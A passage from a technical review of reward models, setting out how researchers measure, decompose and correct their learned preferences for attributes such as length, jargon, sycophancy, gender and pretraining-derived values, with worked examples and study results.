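| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |

Each change is in the direction the scorer prefers, but its size doesn't match the strength of the preference. HPSv2.0 had little room to add men, while the small preferences of HPSv2.1 and PickScore accompanied large falls in the share of men. An implicit value measured on still pictures can't predict by itself how much a generator's output will change.

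Cai and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a scorer's gender preference carries over to a video generator fine-tuned with it. They trained two scorers on 2.94 million pairs that showed the same activity and ethnicity but different genders, always marking the man as preferred for the first scorer and the woman for the second. The gender gap in the scores was +1.53 for the first scorer and −0.74 for the second. Fine-tuning the same video generator with each scorer produced men in 98% and 65% of videos, respectively.

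The ethnic mix changed much less. White people appeared in about 89% of videos before fine-tuning, and in 87%, 93% and 88% after fine-tuning with HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1 and PickScore respectively. These percentages are converted from the study's figures, which give each group's deviation from an even split. The conversion assumes that the split covers only the groups that appeared in each generator's videos, because the published figures don't add up otherwise.

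Cai and colleagues used three vision-language models to label the videos and had people check 400 of them. The models' labels correlated with the human labels at 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity, so the gender results are more reliable.

### Comparing the three kinds of evidence

Edits come closest to measuring the average causal effect because they compare versions of the same face, but someone has to check what else each edit changed. Matched sets can cover attributes that an editor can't alter without changing something else, though they leave more accidental differences between pictures.

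Optimising pictures against a scorer shows how the scorer changes them in use, but the result also depends on the generator. Suppose a scorer adds 0.3 for a smile and 0.1 for blond hair, and nearly all of a generator's faces already smile. Optimisation would mostly change their hair, and an analyst who looked only at the results would wrongly conclude that the scorer valued blond hair more than smiles. A long optimisation can also produce pictures unlike any in the scorer's training data, and its scores for those pictures may be poor predictors of human choices.

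Findings are more convincing when different methods agree. Cai and colleagues' scores for existing pictures suggest that HPSv2.1 and PickScore slightly favour women, and both scorers made faces more feminine in Mannering and colleagues' experiments. But a low value for one attribute is weak evidence about the others. ImageReward had the weakest link with attractiveness among the preference-trained scorers, yet it was one of the two that most often turned non-White people White.

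The two methods gave different results on race. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS ranked White people highest in matched sets. In Cai and colleagues' pictures, White people did worst of the seven groups under HPSv2.0 and second worst under HPSv2.1. The studies used different pictures and prompts, and possibly different versions of HPS. Cai and colleagues' pictures shared a description but weren't matched in clothing, pose or background. Scoring both sets of pictures with the same version of HPS and the same prompts would show whether the difference comes from the scorer or the pictures.

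## Decomposing the score inside the model

Edits and regressions use only a reward model's inputs and scores. When the model's parameters are public, an analyst can also examine how it calculates the score. The last step of that calculation is usually simple enough to decompose exactly.

### The linear reward head

A typical reward model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, $h$, often several thousand of them. The output layer that developers add to the language model, called the reward head, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

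$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b.$$

The constant $b$ is the same for every response, so the gap between two responses' scores is $w \cdot \Delta h$, where $\Delta h$ is the difference between the two lists.

A single number in $h$ rarely means anything to a reader. But an attribute often corresponds roughly to a direction, which is a fixed combination of the numbers. A common way to find one is to average $h$ over responses with the attribute and subtract the average over matched responses without it. If $u$ is that direction, scaled to length one, the part of the gap that lies along it is

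$$(u \cdot \Delta h)\,(w \cdot u).$$

The first factor is how far apart the two responses are in that direction, and the second is how much the score rises per unit.

Suppose $h$ has only two components, with $w = (0.2, 0.4)$ and $\Delta h = (2, 1)$. The gap is $0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$. If the direction for length is $u = (1, 0)$, the part of the gap along $u$ is $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$, and the remainder is 0.4.

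Now add a direction for confident wording, $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The responses are 2 apart in this direction and the score rises by 0.44 per unit, so the part along it is 0.88. Length and confidence now add up to 1.28, which is more than the whole gap. The two directions aren't at right angles, so both parts include some of the same difference. There are several ways to avoid counting it twice:

| Method | Length | Confidence |
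|---|---|---|
| Remove length first, then confidence | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Remove confidence first, then length | −0.08 | 0.88 |
| Solve for both together | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The last row splits $\Delta h$ into $1.25u + 1.25v$ and multiplies each part by its value per unit. Every row adds up to 0.8, and nothing in the model's weights makes any one row the correct decomposition. Solving for both coefficients together resembles a regression on both attributes, so adding a third attribute could change the answer.

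The angle between two directions depends on the units chosen for each number in $h$, and that choice is arbitrary. Doubling the first number in every $h$ and halving its weight would leave every score unchanged, but the part of the score along the confidence direction, taken alone, would rise from 0.88 to 1.18.

### Reward models built to be decomposed

Some developers build the parts into the reward model. ArmoRM, which Reber and colleagues used in several of their tests of rewriting, predicts separate ratings $s_k$ for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small second network reads the prompt and sets the weights $g_k$:

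$$r(x,y) = \sum_k g_k(x)\, s_k(x,y).$$

These parts always add up to the score, and the ratio of two weights is the exchange rate between two predicted ratings for that prompt. But the weights aren't the implicit values of attributes in the text. Suppose extra length raises predicted helpfulness by 0.2 and predicted correctness by 0.1, and their weights are 0.5 and 0.3. Length then adds 0.13 to the score, even though neither component is labeled as length. The correctness component also predicts a person's rating of correctness rather than correctness itself, and a rater who likes a polished answer may rate it higher on every attribute.

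Decomposed reward models need only ordinary preference pairs. Developers collect $\Delta h$ for many pairs and apply principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to it, and so on. Each direction becomes a separate reward head, and developers can weight the heads to suit a particular group of users. Keeping the directions at right angles prevents double counting, but the directions of real attributes needn't be at right angles. In the example above, length and confidence couldn't both match a principal component. The components also have no names, and Movva and colleagues found with text embeddings that principal components are much harder to describe than a sparse autoencoder's features.

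A sparse autoencoder can also re-express a reward model's own $h$. It approximates $h$ by a sum of directions $d_i$, each multiplied by the activity $f_i$ of one feature, and leaves an error $e$. Substituting this into the reward head gives

$$r = \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot e + \text{constant}.$$

Each active feature therefore makes a definite contribution to the score. The term $w \cdot e$ does not belong to any feature, and it can matter even if $e$ is small, because the autoencoder is trained to reproduce $h$ rather than the score. SARM, a 2026 reward model, avoids this term by placing the autoencoder inside the model and calculating the score from the features alone.

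In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach with the internal numbers of ordinary chatbots. They used publicly available autoencoders and counted how often each feature was active on preferred and rejected responses. They kept the 128 features most strongly associated with preferred responses and the 128 most strongly associated with rejected ones. For any response, they measured how far the chatbot's internal numbers pointed in the direction of each of these 256 features, and they trained a small neural network to turn the measurements into a score.

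With Gemma 2 9B as the chatbot and about 1,000 training pairs for each task, SparseRM predicted preferences for truthful answers more accurately than the four other reward models tested. It also beat most of them on two safety datasets, with less than 1% as many trainable parameters. The other models learned from the same small datasets, so the comparison doesn't show that 256 directions would match a reward model trained on tens of thousands of pairs.

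SparseRM is also harder to interpret than a linear head. The small network can combine the 256 numbers in complicated ways, so no direction has a fixed effect on the score. And because the developers chose features by how often they were active, they could have chosen a feature for lists merely because good answers in the data often contained lists.

### Whether a component matches its name

BiasReducer, by a different team, directly checks feature names. Liu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on $\Delta h$ for each of five reward models and looked for features that tracked seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. They measured each attribute with a program. On new pairs, the best-matching features of an ordinary autoencoder had an average correlation of only 0.26 with these measurements.

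They then reserved one feature for each attribute and trained it to follow the measurement. For most attributes, they also trained the feature to rise when a rewrite added the attribute and fall when a rewrite removed it. Another feature absorbed changes common to all the rewrites, so that general tidying wouldn't count as length or confidence. The average correlation rose to 0.55.

A correlation of 0.55 means that a feature and its measurement share about 30% of their variation. Measurement error may explain some of the rest, since a program can count words exactly but can only estimate sycophancy. Still, an analyst who treated a feature labelled "confidence" as a measure of confidence would often be wrong.

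### Removing a direction

To find out whether a component affects the score, researchers remove it and see what changes. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models this way: three from the Skywork-V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one based on DeBERTa. They found a direction $p$ for each attribute by subtracting averages, then removed it from $h$:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

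With a linear head, this is the same as replacing $w$ with $w - (w \cdot p)\,p$, so the score no longer changes along $p$. In the two-number example, removing length changes $w$ to $(0, 0.4)$ and the gap to 0.4.

To study length, the researchers took school maths problems and gave each one a correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a correct answer that a language model had padded to nearly three times the length. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one, before and after they removed the length direction.

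| Reward model | Ordinary correct answer | Padded correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen, 0.6B) | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen, 8B) | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Allen Institute (Llama, 8B) | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-V2 (Llama, 8B) | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model couldn't tell correct answers from incorrect ones of similar length, but it strongly preferred padded answers. The newer models penalised padding by 7.5 to 25 percentage points. Removing one direction eliminated most of the effect of padding in four of the five models, but only about a quarter of it in the fifth. Accuracy on ordinary answers stayed almost unchanged in the four newer models.

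The direction came from the same kind of padded answers as the test, so it might represent one language model's style of padding. Fein and colleagues repeated the experiment with naturally varying answers to open-ended prompts. They used the longest and shortest of 64 answers to find a new direction. Among answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.10 to 0.04.

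Another method fits a curve to score as a function of length and subtracts it from the score. This reduced the correlation between length and score across all prompts together from 0.32 to 0.04, but the average size of the correlation within prompts was 0.12, slightly larger than before. The correlation within prompts matters for best-of-N sampling because the sampler chooses among responses to the same prompt.

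### Hedging and answer order

Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer made the reward models 22.6 percentage points less likely, on average, to score it above an incorrect one. After Fein and colleagues removed a single direction for uncertainty, the penalty was close to zero in every model.

The removal also weakened a reasonable preference. When the 8B Llama version of Skywork-V2 ranked the answers to a maths question correctly, it had always preferred the plain correct answer to the hedged one. After the removal, it did so only 59.9% of the time. The result was more useful on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Before the removal, the model almost always preferred the plain correct answer, whether or not it had ranked the answers correctly. Afterwards, it did so 65.4% of the time when it had ranked them correctly and 33.7% of the time when it hadn't.

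In a related experiment, researchers labelled each answer as low, medium or high confidence and checked whether the reward model favoured higher confidence on questions it got right. Completely removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the 8B Qwen version of Skywork-V2, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the 8B Llama version. The drop suggests that the Llama version's confidence directions also contained useful information about which answers were right. Removing half of each direction left that version's correlation unchanged.

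The results are weaker for answer order, meaning the order of the options within a question. On multiple-choice maths questions, the standard deviation of the DeBERTa model's accuracy across positions was 27.7 percentage points, and removing the directions for position reduced it to 4.3. Removal usually changed little in the four newer models. For the smallest Skywork model, for example, the standard deviation fell from 17.2 to 16.0. Fein and colleagues group answer order with the biases that a linear correction can fix, but their evidence supports this mainly for DeBERTa.

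### Sycophancy and model-specific style

To test for sycophancy, the researchers had the user suggest an answer. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models favoured the wrong answer on 24% to 63% of the questions they otherwise got right. The 8B Qwen version of Skywork-V2 had the lowest rate and DeBERTa had the highest.

On questions from BIG-Bench, a broad collection of tasks, removing a direction for agreement reduced both harmful and helpful agreement in the 8B Qwen model. The share of wrong suggestions it followed fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, and the share of right suggestions it followed when it would otherwise have been wrong fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. In maths, the removal made the Allen Institute's model follow more wrong suggestions (88.7% instead of 75.6%) and far fewer right ones (27.6% instead of 96.3%).

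Fein and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is hard to correct linearly. Part of the reason is that their sycophancy direction separates agreement from disagreement whether or not the user is right, so removing it should reduce warranted agreement too. A better direction would represent only unwarranted agreement, but the models may not have one. Linear classifiers trained on $h$ to distinguish warranted from unwarranted agreement had AUCs from 0.49, no better than guessing, to 0.77.

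They also tested whether reward models favour the style of particular language models. For each of ten language models, they measured how likely a response was under that model compared with the other nine, then correlated this with the reward score over 4,800 responses. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models tended to give higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

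This is a raw comparison across prompts, so Qwen-like responses may be better, or more common on prompts with high scores. The claim that style resists correction also relies on classifiers, which could often still detect style in $h$ after the researchers removed one direction. This shows that information about style remains in $h$, but not how much of it affects the score.

When the researchers removed length, the five models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Removing several biases together gave about the same result. Their statistical test counted any drop of less than five points as acceptable, which is lenient for a benchmark where the top five models are only about five points apart. The average also includes DeBERTa, which started at 26.4% and had little accuracy to lose. The Allen Institute's model fell from 79.8% to 77.9% with length removed.

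### Editing the reward head

BiasReducer changes the weights $w$ directly. For each attribute $a$, it finds the direction $C_a$ in which $h$ tends to move, across ordinary responses, when the attribute's feature becomes more active. The edited weights are

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C_a}{C_a \cdot C_a}\,C_a.$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ removes all of the score's dependence along $C_a$, and a smaller value removes only part. For each attribute, Liu and colleagues chose the $\lambda$ that changed scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than two percentage points. On a new dataset, the method ranks the edits without using people's choices and combines up to four of them.

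The table gives average accuracy for the five reward models on three benchmarks of misleading style. The fine-tuned models received further training on preference data designed to reduce bias.

| Benchmark | Original | Fine-tuned | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

These gains don't show that the edited models value style correctly. Arena-StyleConflict contains only pairs where people preferred the shorter answer to one at least 30% longer and at least as heavily formatted. A model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%, so the benchmark can't detect an excessive penalty for length. The length edit for Skywork-V2 (1.7B) on this benchmark used $\lambda = 1.5$. Since $w' \cdot C_a = (1-\lambda)\,w \cdot C_a$, that edit alone turned any credit for the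 length direction into a penalty half as large.

RM-Bench-Hard has a similar limitation, because the better response in each pair always has the plainer style. Shinoda and colleagues also tested easy pairs, where the better response is the more polished one. The curve-fitting correction for length raised FsfairX's accuracy on the hard pairs from 49.8% to 80.1% but lowered it on the easy pairs from 88.4% to 59.6%. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%. Liu and colleagues' two-point limit restricts such losses on ordinary pairs, but they didn't report results for the edited models on a general benchmark.

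They trained two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B, with the original and edited versions of RM-Mistral-7B. The edited version led to shorter answers, averaging 285 words instead of 331 for Qwen and 291 instead of 318 for Llama. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as judge, rated Qwen's answers slightly higher (4.53 instead of 4.29 out of 10) and Llama's the same. This suggests that the original reward model gave too much credit for length, although the test used only 100 prompts and the reward model that had gained most on Arena-StyleConflict.

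Better benchmark results also don't confirm that features track the attributes they are named after, such as length. When Liu and colleagues trained the autoencoder without the text measurements, the correlation between features and attributes fell to 0.17. The resulting edits still raised accuracy by 7.1 points on RM-Bench-Hard and 13.7 on Arena-StyleConflict, compared with 8.3 and 18.0 for the full method.

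The choice of direction mattered more. When they edited along the autoencoder's own direction for a feature, the average gain from a single edit was 0.6 points or less on every benchmark, compared with 6.0 to 15.7 points along $C_a$. Either the scores hardly depended on the features' own directions, or $C_a$ included other things that tend to accompany each attribute, such as completeness for length.

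### Freezing neurons

Shinoda and colleagues' method of freezing neurons that track surface features, called CIRM, intervenes earlier in the calculation. They chose the neurons by their correlations with the features on 500 examples, and froze 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, and 0.085% of those in FsfairX. With the frozen values written as $m^*$, the comparison between two responses becomes

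$$r(y_1, m^*) - r(y_2, m^*),$$

which keeps only the effects that bypass the selected neurons. Most of the neurons that correlated best with surface features were in the early layers. A change there passes through the rest of the network, so its effect on the score can't be calculated from $w$ alone.

The effects on accuracy were small:

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GRM | 88.96% → 89.13% | 67.95% → 68.55% |
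| FsfairX | 86.68% → 86.80% | 71.33% → 71.24% |

The researchers report no confidence intervals, and changes this small could easily be noise. The simple length penalty again helped FsfairX more, raising its RewardBench accuracy to 89.67%.

They also used the reward models to label preference data. Freezing GRM's neurons reduced the share of pairs in which it preferred the longer answer from 54.9% to 51.7%, but for FsfairX the share stayed at about 63%. Training Llama 3 8B on labels from the altered FsfairX instead of the original still raised its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chatbot answers, from 37.8% to 39.5%. A weaker preference for length can't explain that improvement, so it must have come from some other change in the labels or from chance.

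### Combining internal evidence with edits

Internal measurements can help explain why an edit changed the score. Suppose a language model lengthens a response and the score rises by 0.5. The change equals $w \cdot (h_{\text{after}} - h_{\text{before}})$, so an analyst can divide it among known directions. If 0.1 comes from the length direction and 0.35 from the formatting direction, the language model probably changed the layout, which the analyst can check by reading the text. The numbers depend on how the analyst handles overlapping directions, so it helps to calculate them in more than one way.

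Edits can also test what a direction represents. If a direction represents length in general, removing it should weaken the effect of lengthening on the score, even when the longer texts come from a rewriter whose texts weren't used to define the direction. Removing it should not change the effects of unrelated edits, such as correcting a wrong date. A useful comparison is to remove a random direction that changes scores by a similar amount, because any large disturbance may weaken an edit's effect.

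Estimating an attribute's average causal effect still requires editing the text, and internal evidence can't replace those edits. A direction gets its name from the texts used to find it, and removing it creates internal values that may not correspond to any response a person could write. Decomposing the final sum also doesn't explain how the network calculated $h$. For example, a direction for correctness could add 0.6 to the score of a wrong answer because confident wording had moved $h$ along that direction. The analyst would see this only by rewriting the answer in a less confident tone.

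## Where a valuation comes from and whether it is a fault

Suppose an analyst finds that adding jargon to a response raises a reward model's score by 0.3. An edit to the reward head could reduce that increase to 0.1, remove it or turn it into a penalty, but the measurement doesn't show which of these would be an improvement. To call the 0.3 a fault, the analyst needs a standard to compare it with.

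An analyst can judge a reward model's valuation against the choices in its training data. If annotators favoured jargon as much as the score implies, the model has learned what was in the data its developers gave it. The analyst could instead use what people choose between two versions of a response that differ only in jargon, or what people would endorse on reflection, with the relevant facts and enough time. The same reward model can meet one of these standards and fail another. Annotators may have picked answers with jargon because those answers were more accurate, but may reject jargon when accuracy is equal. They may also pick a flattering answer over a plain one and later agree that chatbots shouldn't flatter them.

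### Five attributes, judged by models and by people

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared reward models with people on five attributes: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). They tested the first three on 100 questions from Chatbot Arena. They tested sycophancy on 100 generated questions that express an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy, and vagueness on 100 questions about language-processing research, where they considered a preference for vague answers a clear flaw.

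GPT-4o wrote the pairs with RATE, the double-rewriting method. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four reward models trained on the same Skywork preference data scored the pairs, and three chatbots judged them directly.

The researchers report two figures for each attribute. Skew is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the attribute. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model and the human majority disagree. Both are needed because the model and the human majority could each prefer the version with more jargon in half the pairs and still disagree about every pair.

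The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. Miscalibration exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness and averaged 39.4% over all five attributes. The jargon result is worse than it sounds. If the reward models had picked the jargon version at random in 47.5% of pairs, they would have disagreed with people in

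$$0.475 \times 0.791 + 0.525 \times 0.209 \approx 48.5\%$$

of them. So their scores matched people's choices on these pairs slightly less often than random picks would have.

The results for structure are very different. The reward models preferred lists 89.5% of the time, but people preferred them about as often, and miscalibration was only 12.6%, so the high rate alone doesn't show a bias. The appendix prints the same prompt for removing structure as for removing sycophancy. This is probably a mistake in the appendix, but if the researchers used that prompt for both, the structure pairs are unreliable. On sycophancy, people were split roughly evenly. The reward models chose the agreeable version slightly less often than people did, but the chatbot judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

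Some of the human verdicts are weak. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Three people tossing coins would average

$$\tfrac14 \times 1 + \tfrac34 \times \tfrac23 = 75\%.$$

The actual agreement rates were 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. Annotators could also declare a tie, which lowers the rate expected by chance to about 71% if they pick all three options equally often. Either way, there was hardly any consensus on these two attributes for a reward model to match. Agreement on vagueness was much higher, at 85.7%, but the three annotators for that attribute were the researchers themselves, who already regarded vagueness as a flaw.

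### From training choices to scores

The researchers then looked for the same attributes in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one response had the attribute, annotators had chosen the response with a list 65.5% of the time and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time. The training choices lean slightly towards jargon, although people in the controlled pairs mostly rejected it. One explanation is that jargon in ordinary data tends to come with expert answers, and the controlled pairs removed that advantage. Different annotators and questions could also explain part of the gap.

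Across the five attributes, the correlation between having more of an attribute and winning the controlled comparison averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may amplify small imbalances in their training data. The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because they didn't remove the imbalances and retrain from scratch.

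They tried to correct the trained reward models by fine-tuning them on pairs in which only the rejected response had a given attribute. To make these pairs, they took training pairs in which neither response had the attribute and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected one, leaving the chosen one unchanged. They fine-tuned each model on 500 to 1,000 examples per attribute, including some ordinary pairs for structure and jargon. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

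| Attribute | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. But only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from zero. Estimated miscalibration rose for structure and sycophancy, because the method penalises an attribute whether or not people dislike it. The reward models had already preferred lists about as often as people did, so training them to score lists lower made them match human preferences less closely. A developer who wants to match human choices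 therefore has to measure those choices before deciding which attributes to penalise.

### Combinations that the training data lack

Jargon that mostly appears in good answers creates the overlap problem again, this time for the reward model instead of the analyst. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested how much it matters. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset whose responses have ratings from 0 to 5 for several qualities, and set the true reward themselves:

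$$r = \tfrac14 \times \text{truthfulness} + \tfrac34 \times \text{instruction following}.$$

They labelled pairs with this formula and trained reward models on the text and labels, without the ratings. Each training set had 15,000 pairs, but the correlation between the two qualities varied between sets.

Pairs where one response is better on both qualities say nothing about the weights, since that response wins whatever the weights are. Only pairs where the two qualities favour different responses are informative. If the differences follow a normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the share of informative pairs is

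$$\frac12 - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

The table shows this share along with the reward models' accuracy on new pairs.

| Correlation in training | Informative pairs | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, qualities in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Pairs in which the two qualities conflict are harder even for the model trained with no correlation, so the correlation's effect is the fall from 64.5% to 57.8% in the last column. A developer who tested only on data like the training data would see a drop of less than two points and miss most of the problem. Across all of UltraFeedback, the correlation between the two qualities is 0.63.

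### When users' goals affect the prompts

The training data can also mislead because of who made the choices. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of a medical expert who asks a chatbot about a niche condition. The question leads to technical answers, and the expert likes technical detail. A reward model trained on these choices, without information about the user's expertise, may favour the same style for a worried patient who asks about that condition. The user's expertise is a confounder, meaning it affects both which responses people compare and which ones they prefer.

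Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied this with HH-RLHF. In the original dataset, annotators judged answers to ordinary requests for helpfulness and answers to provocative prompts for harmlessness. *Distributional Preference Learning*, a 2023 paper, supplied artificial labels for the harmlessness of answers to ordinary requests and the helpfulness of answers to provocative prompts. With these labels, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary how often the type of prompt matched the labeller's goal.

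They trained three kinds of reward model and gave each one the labeller's goal. The simplest received the goal as an extra input. The second had a separate output for each goal. The adversarial version also had a network trained to predict the goal from the reward model's activations, and training penalised the reward model whenever the prediction was correct, which discouraged reliance on the type of prompt. The table gives accuracy on new pairs where the prompt did not match the goal.

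| Training prompts that matched the goal | Goal as input | Separate outputs | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The bottom row represents HH-RLHF as its developers collected it. In that row, the adversarial model reached 68.4% on matching pairs but did little better than guessing on non-matching pairs, and its more elaborate design didn't help. When just 10% of the training prompts didn't match, it gained more than five points.

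This limits what we can infer about people from an implicit value. Suppose an analyst adds a safety warning to answers about baking, and a reward model trained on HH-RLHF scores them 0.4 higher. The 0.4 may measure the reward model accurately, but nobody in the training data judged the harmlessness of baking advice, so the figure is the network's extrapolation rather than a record of anyone's preference.

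These experiments gave the reward models the labellers' goals, which real datasets rarely record. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking annotators to explain their choices, assigning prompts to them at random, and generating pairs that differ in one attribute. Random assignment would break the link between the medical expert and the niche question, because patients would judge answers to that question too.

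### One score for people who disagree

Even with random assignment, a reward model gives a response one score, though people want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects annotators' judgements but isn't available to the reward model, such as an annotator's expertise.

Suppose half the annotators are experts, for whom jargon is worth 2 points, and half are lay readers, for whom it is worth −1. In pairs that differ only in jargon, the experts choose it 88% of the time and the lay readers 27% of the time. The pooled data show jargon winning 57.5% of the time, so a Bradley-Terry reward model learns a value of

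$$\log\frac{0.575}{0.425} \approx 0.3.$$

This could be the 0.3 from the start of the section. It predicts the pooled choices exactly, so it is not a fault by the standard of the training data. But it is far too low for the experts and has the wrong sign for the lay readers. It is also lower than the average of the two groups' values, 0.5, because a group's choices change less and less as its preference gets stronger.

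Pooling can also reverse a majority preference. Suppose 60% of annotators are experts who always rank a technical answer first, a plain answer second and a vague answer last. The other 40% are lay readers who always rank the plain answer first, the vague one second and the technical one last. If every pair of answers comes up equally often, the results are:

| Answer | Wins against the others | Average |
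|---|---|---|
| Technical | 60% against plain, 60% against vague | 60% |
| Plain | 40% against technical, 100% against vague | 70% |
| Vague | 40% against technical, 0% against plain | 20% |

The Bradley-Terry model fitted to these results scores the plain answer about 0.31 above the technical one, so it predicts that 58% of people would choose the plain answer, when only 40% would. If developers left the vague answer out of the data, the technical answer would score higher, so which of the two scores higher depends on a third answer.

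This is an instance of a general result, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar summarise. Averaging over hidden context amounts to using the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how well they do against all the others, averaged over voters. The rule is defensible, and some people would say the plain answer deserves to win because nobody ranks it last. But developers who train a reward model this way have adopted a voting rule, usually without deciding to.

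*Distributional Preference Learning* proposes predicting a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide range can indicate hidden context, and developers can then choose responses that score reasonably well even at the low end of their range. In the example, the technical answer would have a wide range because its score depends heavily on the reader. However, an analyst can't tell from a wide range what the missing information is.

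Hidden context can also arise when one person weighs several considerations. An annotator may like one answer's clarity and the other's caution, but the label records only the winner. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) argue in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* that such labels mostly reflect the dominant consideration. When developers repeatedly generate new answers, label them with a model and train on the result, each round can add to the imbalance. In the paper's experiments, the mix of features behind the preferences drifted further from the original over successive rounds.

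### Values inherited from the base model

Preference data can't explain everything a reward model values, because developers build it from a language model already trained on other text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) shows that some of the language model's biases carry over into the reward model's scores.

Their method, exhaustive token search, scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in the reward model's vocabulary as a response to a question with a one-word answer. This leaves out longer answers, but it requires no sampling or list of candidate words. In earlier work, some of the same researchers had asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama by the same developer with the same preference data scored versions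 of "Freedom" highest.

The new study tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of such questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst. It compared how the models ranked words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "freedom", and with communion, such as "love" and "family". On questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. On questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models had an average of 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

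The reversal matters because a reward model might rank a word highly just because it is a common answer. A list of words for moral concerns gave less convincing results, because the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity went in the same direction whether the question was about the best thing or the worst. Ranking loyalty words highly as answers to both questions isn't evidence that a model values loyalty.

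The base models themselves have the same leanings. Christian and colleagues found the agency and communion pattern in the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B give to words, both before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions. They also treated the difference between the two models as an implied reward, much as direct preference optimization does. A plain ratio of probabilities exaggerates tokens that neither model would ever produce, so they weighted it by the average probability:

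$$\tfrac12(p+q)(\log q - \log p),$$

where $p$ is the token's probability under Gemma and $q$ its probability under Llama. A word with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 scores 0.35, while a junk token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million scores almost nothing, although its ratio is far larger. Over the whole vocabulary, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, above only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes.

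Ten public reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so the researchers also trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical preference data and training settings. With about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the two reward models narrowed early, levelled off about a third of the way through training, and never closed. With another dataset, they varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. More data reduced the gap, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. The choice of dataset made little difference.

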